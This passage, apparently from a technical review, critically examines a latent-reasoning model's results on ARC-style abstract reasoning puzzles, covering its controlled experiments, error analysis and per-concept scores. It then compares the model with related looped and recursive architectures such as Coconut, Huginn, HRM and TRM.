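The perfect results are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. The copying test had 12 outputs at each of four levels, but the demonstrations already contained one and two copies, so only 24 of the 48 outputs went beyond what the model had been shown. The model didn't fail at any tested level of either operation, and the researchers didn't try higher levels to find where it would.

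The model fails at sorting and nesting in different ways. In sorting puzzles with eight bars, only 3 of the 24 answers had the right dimensions, so most errors went beyond swapping two neighbouring bars. In nesting puzzles with five frames, all 36 answers had the right dimensions, and on average more than 99.9% of their cells were correct. The typical mistake was a single wrong decision about whether something lay inside all the frames.

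### Adding a matching demonstration

A model that fails on eight bars may be unable to carry out the rule on that many, or it may be able to do so but fail to extend a rule it has only seen with three or four. To separate these explanations, Engdahl and colleagues kept the test inputs identical and changed only the demonstrations. In the "short" version, the demonstrations stop at three or four bars or frames. The "supported" version includes one demonstration at the full difficulty of the test, which should fix the failures if the model only has trouble extrapolating but make little difference if it can't execute the rule.

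| | Short demonstrations | With a matching demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Five nested frames, either answer correct | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Five nested frames, first answer correct | 15 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Eight bars, either answer correct | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Eight bars, first answer correct | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Engdahl and colleagues conclude that the model fails at nesting mostly because it doesn't extrapolate. They conclude that its sorting failures also come from errors in execution, because 11 of the 24 outputs stayed wrong even with the matching demonstration.

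The sorting result is solid. Thirteen outputs changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong, which would almost never happen by chance. The nesting result is weaker evidence than the jump to 24 of 24 suggests, because only five outputs changed, and five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. The system's first answer also barely improved. With the matching demonstration, one of its two answers was always correct, but in eight cases it was the second. The demonstration may have helped the system produce the correct answer without leading it to rank that answer first.

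For sorting, the matching demonstration could also help by showing the output size needed for eight bars, since most of the original answers had the wrong size. The paper doesn't report the dimensions of the answers in the rerun, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from getting the size right and how much from better sorting.

### Can the model combine two rules?

BDH-CQ scored 0 out of 72 when it had to swap two colours in a small pattern and move the pattern to a marked position. This is the most widely repeated failure in the paper, but the experiment doesn't establish either of two conclusions drawn from it. The popular one is that BDH-CQ can apply one rule but can't combine two. The other comes from the Hugging Face critique of the paper by Engdahl and colleagues, which calls the result catastrophic and attributes it to a "fundamental object–property binding limitation".

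Each puzzle has a three-by-three pattern of colours in the top left corner of the grid. The researchers tested three changes to the pattern (clockwise rotation, horizontal reflection and a swap of two colours), first alone and then combined with a move to a grey marker. They ran every test on three families of patterns, which gave 24 outputs per family and 72 per condition. In the original family, the patterns share one layout and differ only in their colours. The other two families have shuffled layouts.

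| Operation | Alone | Combined with the move |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the marker | 72 of 72 | |
| Rotation | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Reflection | 72 of 72 | 47 of 72 |
| Colour swap, all families | 26 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Colour swap, original family | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Colour swap, two shuffled families | 2 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The rotation row shows that the model can combine two rules, since it rotated and moved the pattern correctly every time. It reflected and moved the pattern correctly about two times in three, and the paper describes the results as varying sharply between families. In a separate experiment in the appendix, the model solved 38 of 40 puzzles that applied four operations in sequence, all aligned with the grid's axes.

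To show that a model fails at combining two operations, you first have to show that it can do each of them separately. In the shuffled families, the model managed the colour swap by itself in only 2 of 48 cases, so it could not be expected to do the swap and the move together. As Engdahl and colleagues point out, two thirds of the 72 failures therefore provide no evidence about whether the model can combine operations.

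The original family, by contrast, shows a real failure. The model solved the swap alone 24 times out of 24 and the move alone every time, but never the two together, which can't be bad luck. However, this test covers only one pair of operations on one set of patterns with a fixed layout. The model also had trouble with the swap in other layouts, so it may never have learned a general colour swap here. It may instead have relied on something about the fixed layout that stopped working once the pattern moved. The experiment can't settle whether it did.

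In this invented example of the task, letters stand for colours, dots for empty cells and # for the grey marker. The rule is to swap red (R) and blue (B) and move the pattern so that its top left cell covers the marker.

```
input            correct output     moved, not swapped

R B G . . .      . . . . . .        . . . . . .
Y R P . . .      . . . . . .        . . . . . .
B G Y . . .      . . . . . .        . . . . . .
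. . . # . .      . . . B R G        . . . R B G
. . . . . .      . . . Y B P        . . . Y R P
. . . . . .      . . . R G Y        . . . B G Y
```

The third grid is a plausible wrong answer. It moves the pattern correctly and gets 32 of the 36 cells right, but it scores zero. A model that swapped the colours but left the pattern in the corner would also score zero. The paper reports only the number of exact matches for this experiment, so readers can't tell whether the model usually failed to swap the colours, failed to move the pattern, or produced something else.

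Another experiment makes the failure more puzzling. Each task defined a new colour code through its demonstrations, such as red becomes green and green becomes yellow, and the model had to apply the code to two new sequences. It got all 96 outputs right with its first answer, with codes covering two to eight colours. Swapping two colours is a simple code of this kind. BDH-CQ can therefore pick up a set of colour replacements from examples and apply it, which counts against a fundamental problem with binding colours. But it can't reliably apply such a replacement within a shuffled three-by-three pattern. Running the two-colour swap on sequences, or the eight-colour codes on the patterns, would help explain why, but the paper reports neither test.

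All of these combination puzzles demonstrate the combined operation. The model sees patterns that have been both rotated and moved, then does the same to a new pattern. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) sets a harder test. Its examples show single transformations (such as moving L-shaped objects down or flipping green ones) and simpler combinations, and the solver must work out a more complex combination it has never seen. BDH-CQ's 72 out of 72 on rotation doesn't show that it could pass such a test.

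### Results by concept

ConceptARC allows a broader survey, with ten puzzles (30 test inputs) for each of its 16 concepts. The table shows the results from the first of BDH-CQ's two runs, with two answers allowed. The last column, from *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, shows the share of individual test inputs that people solved when allowed three guesses.

| Concept | Whole puzzles, of 10 | Single inputs, of 30 | People, single inputs |
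|---|---|---|---|
| Filled and not filled | 9 | 29 | 96% |
| Top and bottom, 2D | 9 | 28 | 95% |
| Extend to boundary | 8 | 28 | 93% |
| Clean up | 8 | 26 | 97% |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 7 | 26 | 93% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 7 | 25 | 91% |
| Extract objects | 7 | 22 | 86% |
| Complete shape | 6 | 26 | 85% |
| Center | 6 | 25 | 94% |
| Count | 6 | 25 | 88% |
| Above and below | 5 | 21 | 90% |
| Move to boundary | 5 | 19 | 91% |
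| Same and different | 4 | 22 | 88% |
| Inside and outside | 4 | 20 | 91% |
| Copy | 2 | 20 | 94% |
| Order | 2 | 12 | 83% |

With only ten puzzles per concept, most of the middle of the table could easily come out in a different order on another set. The contrast between the top and the bottom is more dependable. Engdahl and colleagues write that the 95% intervals for scores of 9 out of 10 and 2 out of 10 "overlap broadly", but the intervals they report, 59.6% to 98.2% and 5.7% to 51.0%, don't overlap.

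Order has the lowest human score in the table, and it is hard for language models too. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same puzzles. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 87% of all inputs but 73% of those on order, its worst concept. One of the ten order puzzles is also defective. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a misplaced cell in one of its demonstrations. This could explain at most one of BDH-CQ's failures. The low score also fits the controlled experiment, in which sorting failed beyond five or six bars.

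Copy looks more like a weakness of BDH-CQ in particular. People find it easy, and Qwen3.5-27B does about as well on it as on the average concept. BDH-CQ solved two of the ten copy puzzles, but in the controlled test it copied a pattern to as many as four places without error. The controlled puzzles all come from one generator and always mark the destinations in grey. The ConceptARC puzzles are ten variations on copying, written by hand, and the solver has to work out what to copy and where in each one.

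On clean-up puzzles, where the solver removes stray cells or repairs a damaged pattern, BDH-CQ's first answer was right for 23 of 30 inputs (77%). Beger and colleagues measured 47% for OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that did better than people on the benchmark as a whole. They suggest that language models struggle to write out large, complicated grids. A model that only produces grids may have an advantage here, and so may one that has trained on these puzzles.

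The training overlap also matters for BDH-CQ's most flattering comparison, which is with people. Its first answer was correct for 69% of all individual inputs, while Beger and colleagues reported 73% first-try accuracy for people, who had not practised on ConceptARC beforehand.

### Solving part of a puzzle

BDH-CQ solved 77.9% of the individual inputs in ConceptARC but only 59.4% of the whole puzzles. The gap comes from 52 puzzles that it only partly solved.

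| Test inputs solved | Puzzles | If successes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 |
| One | 15 | 18 |
| Two | 37 | 64 |
| All three | 95 | 76 |

All three inputs in a puzzle follow the same rule, yet in a third of the puzzles BDH-CQ solved only one or two of them. If it always either found the rule and applied it without error or failed to find it, every puzzle would be in the top or bottom row. The last column shows the results expected if each input had a 77.9% chance of success regardless of the others. Compared with that, success on one input does make success on the others more likely, as it should if the model picks up something general from the demonstrations.

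The model solved 20 inputs across the copy puzzles, which have three inputs each. Six of those came from the two puzzles it solved completely, and the other 14 came from the eight it failed. At least six of those eight must therefore have had two inputs right and one wrong.

Engdahl and colleagues take the partial successes as evidence that the model doesn't apply the transformation consistently. This could happen because the model follows a narrower rule that gives the right answer only for some inputs, such as "copy the shape to the right" when the rule is "copy the shape to the empty side". It might also have the right rule but make mistakes applying it to a large or crowded grid, or one of the three inputs might be harder than the others. The finished grids don't show which explanation is right for any given puzzle.

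Tests of models that can state their rules show that a grid is an unreliable guide to whether the model found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues asked several models to state the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave a wrong grid, it still stated the intended rule about 30% of the time. So some of BDH-CQ's 374 correct grids probably don't reflect the intended rule, and some of its 106 wrong ones may come from applying that rule badly.

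The gap between solving single inputs and solving whole puzzles also appears in models that reason in text. Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with ten test inputs each. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. ConceptARC has three inputs per puzzle, which makes it a fairly lenient test of consistency, and BDH-CQ would presumably solve fewer puzzles completely if each had ten.

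The same study suggests that more examples could help. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small Transformer with 18 million parameters on the demonstrations from their puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test inputs in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it solved all ten in 58%, better than any of the language models, which had only three demonstrations. The Transformer learns by changing its parameters and BDH-CQ doesn't, so the result may not carry over. It is, however, consistent with the experiment with the matching demonstration.

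### Why gravity scored 2.9%, then 80% or more

In the paper's appendix, the researchers group puzzles by the operation they require. GPT-5.6 wrote 1,131 puzzles from prompts that each named one of 16 operations. BDH-CQ solved 29.8% of them, almost the same as its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 set. Its rates for individual operations ranged from 68.6% for flood fill (colouring in an enclosed area) to 2.9% for gravity (objects fall and stack up). The researchers shuffled the successes and failures among the operations 20,000 times and never got a range that wide.

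BDH-CQ solved between 80% and 100% of the gravity puzzles written by people, which suggests that its weaker results on other gravity puzzles don't come from an ability to fill areas but not to understand falling. Its results on other operations also differed in this way.

| Operation | Puzzles written by GPT-5.6 | Puzzles from the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | 80–100% |
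| Counting objects | 16 of 86 (18.6%) | 85–95% |
| Reflection | 12 of 72 (16.7%) | 72 of 72 outputs |
| Rotation | 19 of 75 (25.3%) | 72 of 72 outputs |
| Overlaying panels | 5 of 48 (10.4%) | 7.5%, with panels that touch |

(The reflection and rotation figures in the last column come from the experiment with three-by-three patterns and count single outputs.)

For the first four operations, difficulty depends far more on how the puzzle is written than on the operation itself. A reflection puzzle can be one pattern on an empty grid, or a crowded scene where the solver must first work out which objects to reflect and across which line. The language model probably wrote more puzzles of the second kind, although the paper doesn't compare them in detail. Only overlaying panels was hard in both versions.

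At least one of the generated puzzles also has an answer that contradicts the rule in its demonstrations, and Engdahl and colleagues don't know how many others do. They had a language model independently label 659 of the puzzles, and its labels matched the requested operation 82.9% of the time. The operations that were hard for BDH-CQ in the generated set weren't reliably the hard ones in the public set. The 16 solve rates therefore describe performance on these 1,131 puzzles and aren't a reliable ranking of the model's skills.

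Simple visual properties explain even less. The researchers compared success with grid size and the number of colours, objects and demonstrations. Grid size was the best predictor, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

### Rules that depend on something else

Engdahl and colleagues also used programs to generate ten sets of puzzles, to avoid the problems of puzzles written by a language model. Each set changes one property in steps, with 40 puzzles at each step. All the puzzles use 12-by-12 grids, three demonstrations and one test input. Some changes greatly reduced the model's accuracy, but several that sound difficult made no detectable difference. The model solved 34 of 40 puzzles that involved counting 10 to 12 objects, compared with 36 of 40 for one to three objects, and it solved all 40 puzzles in which three objects moved independently.

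| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A marker decides which of two rules applies | 40 of 40 | 68 of 120 |
| The number of markers sets a distance, and that number isn't in the demonstrations | 12 of 40 | 0 of 120 |
| Three panels to combine, up from two separate ones | 26 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Two panels that touch, when before they were in opposite corners | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Eight objects resting on one another, up from the shortest chain | 32 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

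In the first row's puzzles, a marker in the corner of the grid determines which of two demonstrated rules applies. Depending on the puzzle, the relevant feature is the marker's colour, position or number of cells. The model has trouble with these puzzles, but variation in the marker alone doesn't explain this, because the model solved all the control puzzles, in which the marker varied but the rule stayed the same.

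The 56.7% success rate may not reflect even a partial ability to choose between the two rules. A model that could carry out both rules and picked one at random would be right half the time, and the 95% interval for the result runs from 48% to 65%. The system can also submit two answers, so it could in principle have tried each rule once. But the comparison with the control puzzles is slightly unfair to the model. With three demonstrations and two rules, one rule can have at most one example, whereas the control puzzles show their one rule three times. Some of the drop may come from having less evidence for each rule rather than from difficulty choosing between them. A control with one rule and one demonstration would have tested this.

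In the second row's puzzles, the number of markers in the grid specifies how far to shift something down, so two markers might mean two cells. The model solved 12 of 40 puzzles when the demonstrations included the number needed for the test, and none of 120 when they didn't. In 40 of those 120, the missing number lay between two that the demonstrations had shown. A person who saw one marker mean a shift of one cell and three markers mean a shift of three would easily work out what two markers mean. At least in this family of puzzles, BDH-CQ seems to treat each number as a separate case to recall. It solved only 30% of the puzzles even when the demonstrations included the right number, so it could have a more basic problem with rules that take their details from a marker.

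The model scored perfectly on extending lines, even when it had to go from demonstrations of up to three cells to tests of eight. A solver can extend a line without knowing the distance, because it can continue until it reaches the edge. In the shifting puzzles, however, it has to turn a count into a distance, and nothing in the test grid shows where to stop.

These puzzles combine panels, as puzzle 0520fde7 does, but the answer contains the cells coloured in any panel rather than those coloured in both. The model could handle two panels in opposite corners but not two that touched, and adding a third panel made the task almost impossible. Engdahl and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble separating one panel from the next. They kept the answer's colour and the expected number of filled cells the same, so changes in these can't explain the failures, but they didn't directly test the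 model's ability to separate panels.

The last row covers objects that rest on one another, so each object's final position depends on those below it. The success rate fell from 80% for the shortest chain to 67.5%, 52.5% and 27.5% for chains of three, five and eight objects. Longer chains also contain more objects, which could also lower the success rate. Three independent objects caused no errors, so the number of objects can't explain the drop at that length, but the experiment had no such control for five or eight. Such stacks may be part of the reason GPT-5.6's gravity puzzles were so hard.

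Each of these results comes from one family of puzzles written by one team. The researchers corrected and reran 240 puzzles in the two-rule experiment because some demonstrations in the first version left out one of the rules. They don't claim that any of the differences would hold for other operations.

### The wrong answers

BDH-CQ failed 282 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and most of its wrong answers resemble the right ones. Engdahl and colleagues compared these failures with the model's failures on the 400 puzzles they had generated to resemble the public ones.

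| Property of the wrong answers | Public set (282) | Generated set (251) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grid dimensions | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Correct set of colours | 78.0% | 72.9% |
| Median share of wrong cells, if the dimensions are correct | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Exact copy of the input | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Changed too few of the cells that needed changing | 7.8% | 15.5% |

Half of the wrong answers with the right dimensions had at most 8.3% of their cells wrong, or about 19 cells on a 15-by-15 grid. The researchers call this consistent with "substantial partial recovery" of the rule.

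That may be too generous, because many puzzles change only a few cells of the input, so a solver can get most of the grid right by copying the input. An answer with 92% of its cells correct might make nearly all of the required changes or almost none of them. The best model in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a transformer trained on similar puzzles, got 89.4% of individual cells right on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.34% of whole grids. Accuracy on the cells that the rule requires a solver to change would be more informative. The BDH-CQ paper counts how many wrong answers changed too few of those cells, but it doesn't report what share of those cells the model got right.

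## Other models that reason without writing out their steps

Several other recent models work on an internal state and write out fewer steps or only the answer. BDH-CQ uses ideas from most of them. These models differ mainly in which part repeats and where they keep information about the task.

### Coconut and continuous thoughts

Coconut, from December 2024, makes a small change to an ordinary language model. A Transformer's last layer produces a vector at each step, the model picks a token from it, and the next step begins with that token's entry in a lookup table. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed both conversions. Their model, built on GPT-2, takes the vector itself as its next input:

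```
written step:      vector → choose a token → look up its entry → next input
continuous step:   vector → next input
```

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, a second marker switches it back, and it writes the answer in words.

The model has to learn this gradually, from problems with written solutions. In the first stage it trains on the full solutions. Each later stage replaces the earliest remaining written step with one or two continuous thoughts, until no written reasoning is left. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the deleted steps.

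Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and on ProsQA, a logic test they designed to have many dead ends. They also trained versions that left out parts of the method.

| Version | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
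| Gradual training, no continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradual training, meaningless pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA comes from its training schedule, since a model trained on the same schedule without continuous thoughts scores 95.5%. On GSM8k, continuous thoughts add 10 points or more over either control (the last two rows), but written reasoning still scores nearly nine points higher than Coconut. Coconut used about a third as many tokens per problem as written reasoning, 8.2 against 25.

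The researchers also interrupted the model after one or two thoughts and made it continue in words. In one ProsQA problem, the most probable next concept after the first thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87, so the model must not have ruled out that branch in its first thought.

A successor called CODI learns differently. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a teacher model writes out its reasoning, and a student model learns to give the right answer while matching the teacher's internal state at certain steps.

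Coconut adds one vector at a time to a growing sequence, while BDH-CQ rewrites a workspace that Engdahl and colleagues describe as made of many vectors. The training objective they disclose also involves only output grids, so there are no written solutions to replace.

### The theory of latent and written steps

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that one state can hold several branches of a search, with a proof for one kind of problem. The task is to find which of two points can be reached from a given start in a network of points joined by one-way links. The paper proves that a two-layer Transformer can do this with a number of continuous thoughts equal to the network's diameter, the longest distance between two points. The best known method using written tokens needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

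Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. After one continuous thought, the state can contain both B and C, and after two it can also contain D and E. A model that writes tokens has to write B or C first. If it picks B and the target is E, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

The quadratic figure comes from the best known method for written tokens, and Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether fewer steps would be enough. Their construction also gives every token its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so the vector holding the branches needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

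The trained models behaved as the proof suggests. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts beat a 12-layer model that wrote its steps, and its states held several branches even though it was trained only on the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. In that model, the strength of local search stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from committing to one branch too soon.

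Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat reasoning as a set of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but these can be done in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. A model that writes one result at a time needs steps in proportion to the total number of calculations (the size). A latent model can do a whole round at once if it is large enough, so it needs steps in proportion to the number of rounds (the depth).

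The advantage of written reasoning is that it can use randomness. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, so it can run algorithms that estimate a total from random trials. Latent steps can't, because they are deterministic. Both advantages rest on unproved assumptions. The one for written reasoning assumes that some totals can be estimated efficiently only by using randomness, which is an open question. For deterministic problems, Xu and Sato cite an earlier result by Saunshi and colleagues that a looped Transformer, which feeds its whole output back in as input, can match written reasoning in the same number of steps.

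They also trained both kinds of model on small problems:

| Task | Looped model | Model that writes its steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combine 64 operations in sequence | 0.8% with 4 loops, 100% with 6 | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Decide whether two points in a network connect | 80.8% with 2 loops, 99.0% with 6 | 88.2% with 32 steps, 100% with 64 |

The first row fits the theory almost too neatly. Combining 64 items in pairs takes exactly six rounds.

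Each loop reprocesses the whole input, while a written step adds one token, so fewer steps don't mean proportionately less work. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take about the same time on modern chips because the chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

ARC puzzles have one correct output, so BDH-CQ probably loses little by being deterministic. The number of refinement steps may matter more. BDH-CQ solved only 11 of the 40 puzzles with stacks of eight objects, where each object's position depends on the one below. Too few steps would cause such failures, but so would other weaknesses. Running the same puzzles with more steps would help identify the cause.

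### The same layers, many times

Looping a block of layers is an older idea than Coconut. The Universal Transformer did it in 2019, and one of its authors was Łukasz Kaiser, now a research adviser to Pathway. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied it to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It has three parts:

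```
e   = P(x)              read the input tokens
s_0 = random numbers    start the state
s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})     repeat r times
p   = C(s_r)            give probabilities for the next token
```

P and C have two layers each, and R has four. When R repeats 32 times, these eight layers act like 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. R holds about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes through it and one through the rest of the model take roughly as much computation as one pass through a 50-billion-parameter model.

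During training, the researchers drew the number of repetitions at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight repetitions.

More repetitions improved Huginn's results on reasoning tests, "sometimes dramatically". Its scores on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, levelled off sooner than those on GSM8k, whose problems need more working out. The effect of adding loops is clearer in Xu and Sato's smaller models. Their accuracy on evaluating arithmetic expressions rose from 43.7% with two loops to 99.4% with four. On edit distance (the least editing needed to turn one string into another), it rose more slowly, from 57.3% with two loops to 72.9%, 86.2% and then 90.7% with eight.

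Each loop is another pass through the block, so waiting time grows with the number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that memory can grow too, because a standard Transformer cache stores separate keys and values for every loop. Geiping and colleagues say loops can share a cache. In BDH-CQ's published equations, the memory and the workspace stay the same size throughout.

Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, runs its layers four times for each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that after training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the models match others with up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. Based on controlled experiments, the paper attributes this to better use of knowledge rather than more knowledge.

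*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes a new kind of training that rewards a model's intermediate states as well as its answer. After this training, the larger Ouro model scored 26.7% on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B, a conventional model trained with a standard reward, scored 3.3%. Those scores correspond to eight problems and one out of 30. The gap can't be attributed to looping alone, because the models also differ in their training reward and original training data, and Ouro does more computation per token. Ouro still writes out its reasoning, and its loops take place within the computation of each token.

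BDH-CQ's refinement rule, H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K), has the same form as Huginn's, but the two models receive different inputs at each step. Huginn receives the whole input every time, which Geiping and colleagues argue a loop needs to be stable. BDH-CQ receives its memory of the demonstrations every time, but in the published equations the query enters only once, at the start. Taken literally, the equations require the workspace to preserve the query grid while the model is also working on it, though Pathway may handle this inside F.

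### HRM and TRM

The models most similar to BDH-CQ are two small puzzle solvers, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of June 2025 and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) of October 2025. Sapient, a Singapore company, built HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau built TRM at Samsung as a simpler version of HRM, and describes it in *Less is More* (2025).

TRM keeps three things: x, the input grid in numerical form; y, its current answer; and z, a set of working notes that need not look like an answer. One small network updates them:

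```
repeat up to 16 times:                    improvement steps
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)            revise the notes
        y = net(y + z)                    revise the answer
```

Suppose the first answer is a poor guess. The network takes the input, the guess and the notes together and rewrites the notes. After six rewrites, it uses the notes to produce a better guess, without the input. Only the presence of the input distinguishes the two jobs, so one network can do both. Each improvement step runs the two-layer network 21 times, so 16 steps add up to 672 layers of computation from a model with 7 million parameters.

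In training, TRM has to produce the correct grid after every improvement step, and each step starts from the previous step's y and z. With this method, called deep supervision, the model learns to improve whatever state it is given.

HRM follows the same general plan but has more parts. It has two networks of four layers each, a fast one for details and a slow one for planning, with 27 million parameters in all. Its makers justified using two networks by analogy with rhythms in the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives a simpler interpretation, in which the slow state is the current answer and the fast state is the notes. HRM also learns a score for when to stop, but Jolicoeur-Martineau says this only shortens training. At test time the model runs all 16 steps.

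TRM's simpler design did better on Sudoku Extreme, solving 87.4% of the puzzles compared with HRM's 55.0%. Giving TRM two separate networks lowered its score to 82.4%, and doubling its layers (with fewer repetitions to compensate) lowered it to 79.5%, probably because a larger model overfits a training set of 1,000 puzzles. Merging y and z into one state lowered it to 71.9%. This result is relevant to BDH-CQ, which separates its memory from its workspace but, in the published equations, has no separate place for a provisional answer.

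*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes a set of additions that raised HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9%, close to the 97.4% that Pathway reported for its own Sudoku system.

On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two answers allowed, TRM scored 44.6%, HRM 40.3%, and an ordinary network of HRM's size 21.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 7.8% and HRM 5.0%.

### How they learn an ARC puzzle

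Both models beat BDH-CQ's 29.5% with far fewer parameters. They do this by training on the test puzzles' demonstrations, though not on the test answers.

Each puzzle gets a code, a vector that the model learns during training. At test time, the model receives the test grid and this code but no demonstrations, so all its information about the rule must come from the code and its trained parameters. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) showed that TRM depends completely on the code. They took the version that ARC Prize uses for verification, which scores 40% on its first answer, and replaced each puzzle's code with a blank or random one. The score fell to zero because the model no longer had any way to identify which rule to apply.

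They also found that voting raises TRM's score by nearly 11 points. TRM normally takes a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, while a single run on the unaltered puzzle scored 29.25%.

Repeating the cycle added only 2.25 points. With voting, the score rose from 38.25% after the first of four cycles to 40.5% after the last. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* similarly reports strong results with far fewer steps, using a training method that gives each step its own intermediate target. For comparison, BDH-CQ gained 8.5 points between its lowest and highest latent effort, though its lowest setting may already include several steps.

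### What ARC Prize found inside HRM

HRM attracted much attention in 2025, mostly for its brain-inspired design. ARC Prize checked its score on 100 semi-private puzzles and got 32%, compared with a claimed 41% on the public set. The drop was on the high side of normal. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%. ARC Prize then changed one part at a time to see where the performance came from.

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
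|---|---|
| Replace HRM's two networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | about 5 points lower at most; no difference with a single outer loop |
| Use more or fewer inner steps than two of each kind | lower |
| Allow two outer loops in training instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight outer loops instead of one | doubled |
| Always run 16 loops in training, without learned stopping | a few points lower |
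| Train with up to 16 loops, but use only one at test time | over 15 points higher than training with one |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the 560 others | 31%, down from 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | almost the same |
| Make 30 altered copies | within 4% of the best result |

The outer loop is the improvement step, in which the model starts again from its previous state. It contributed far more than the two-speed design that gave HRM its name. The Transformer in the first row was not tuned and used less computation than HRM, so even the remaining five points may not be due to the architecture.

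The sixth row shows the most surprising result. A model trained with many loops did much better even when it was allowed only one at test time and so could not refine anything. Much of the benefit of refinement therefore comes from its effect on training. This fits what Roye-Azar and colleagues later saw in TRM, where most of the improvement came in the first cycle.

Training HRM without the other 560 puzzles lowered its score by only a quarter. Those puzzles were its only training on rules outside the test, so HRM learned most of what it used to solve a test puzzle from that puzzle and the others in the test set. ARC Prize wanted to train a separate model on each puzzle but did not have time. It guessed that this approach would score about 21%.

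CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu, learns only from the examples in the puzzle it is solving. It has 76,000 parameters and starts from random values for every puzzle, with no earlier training. ARC Prize (2025) explains that it searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, because a grid generated by a simple rule can be described more briefly than one that isn't. Ordinary training finds that description, which also gives the missing output. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card. It's a stretch to call this latent reasoning, because the system solves each puzzle entirely through training. But its score is a useful lower bound on how much a network can learn from a puzzle's own examples.

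### Training on a puzzle or reading it

HRM and TRM need training before they can attempt a new puzzle, because they have not yet learned a code for it. BDH-CQ only has to read the puzzle's demonstrations.

Engdahl and colleagues cite ARC Prize's costs of $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM, more than 2,000 times BDH-CQ's $0.0007. The HRM figure comes from a run that included training, took more than nine hours and cost $148.50 for 100 puzzles. The TRM figure roughly fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's report that the ARC experiments took around three days on four H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that's $864, or $2.16 for each of 400 puzzles.

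The comparison sets training plus use against BDH-CQ's use alone. It is a fair way to estimate what the next unfamiliar puzzle will cost, but it doesn't show how efficiently the models reason, because it leaves out BDH-CQ's training.

A small Transformer by the developer mvakde also trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations, and it nearly matched TRM's score at about a thousandth of the cost per puzzle.

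HRM's makers told ARC Prize that they chose codes over demonstrations after trying both. Giving the model demonstrations as input worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but codes worked much better on ARC itself, where examples are scarce. BDH-CQ fits that account, because its training data included large collections of generated puzzles.

### Learned codes, and loops for language

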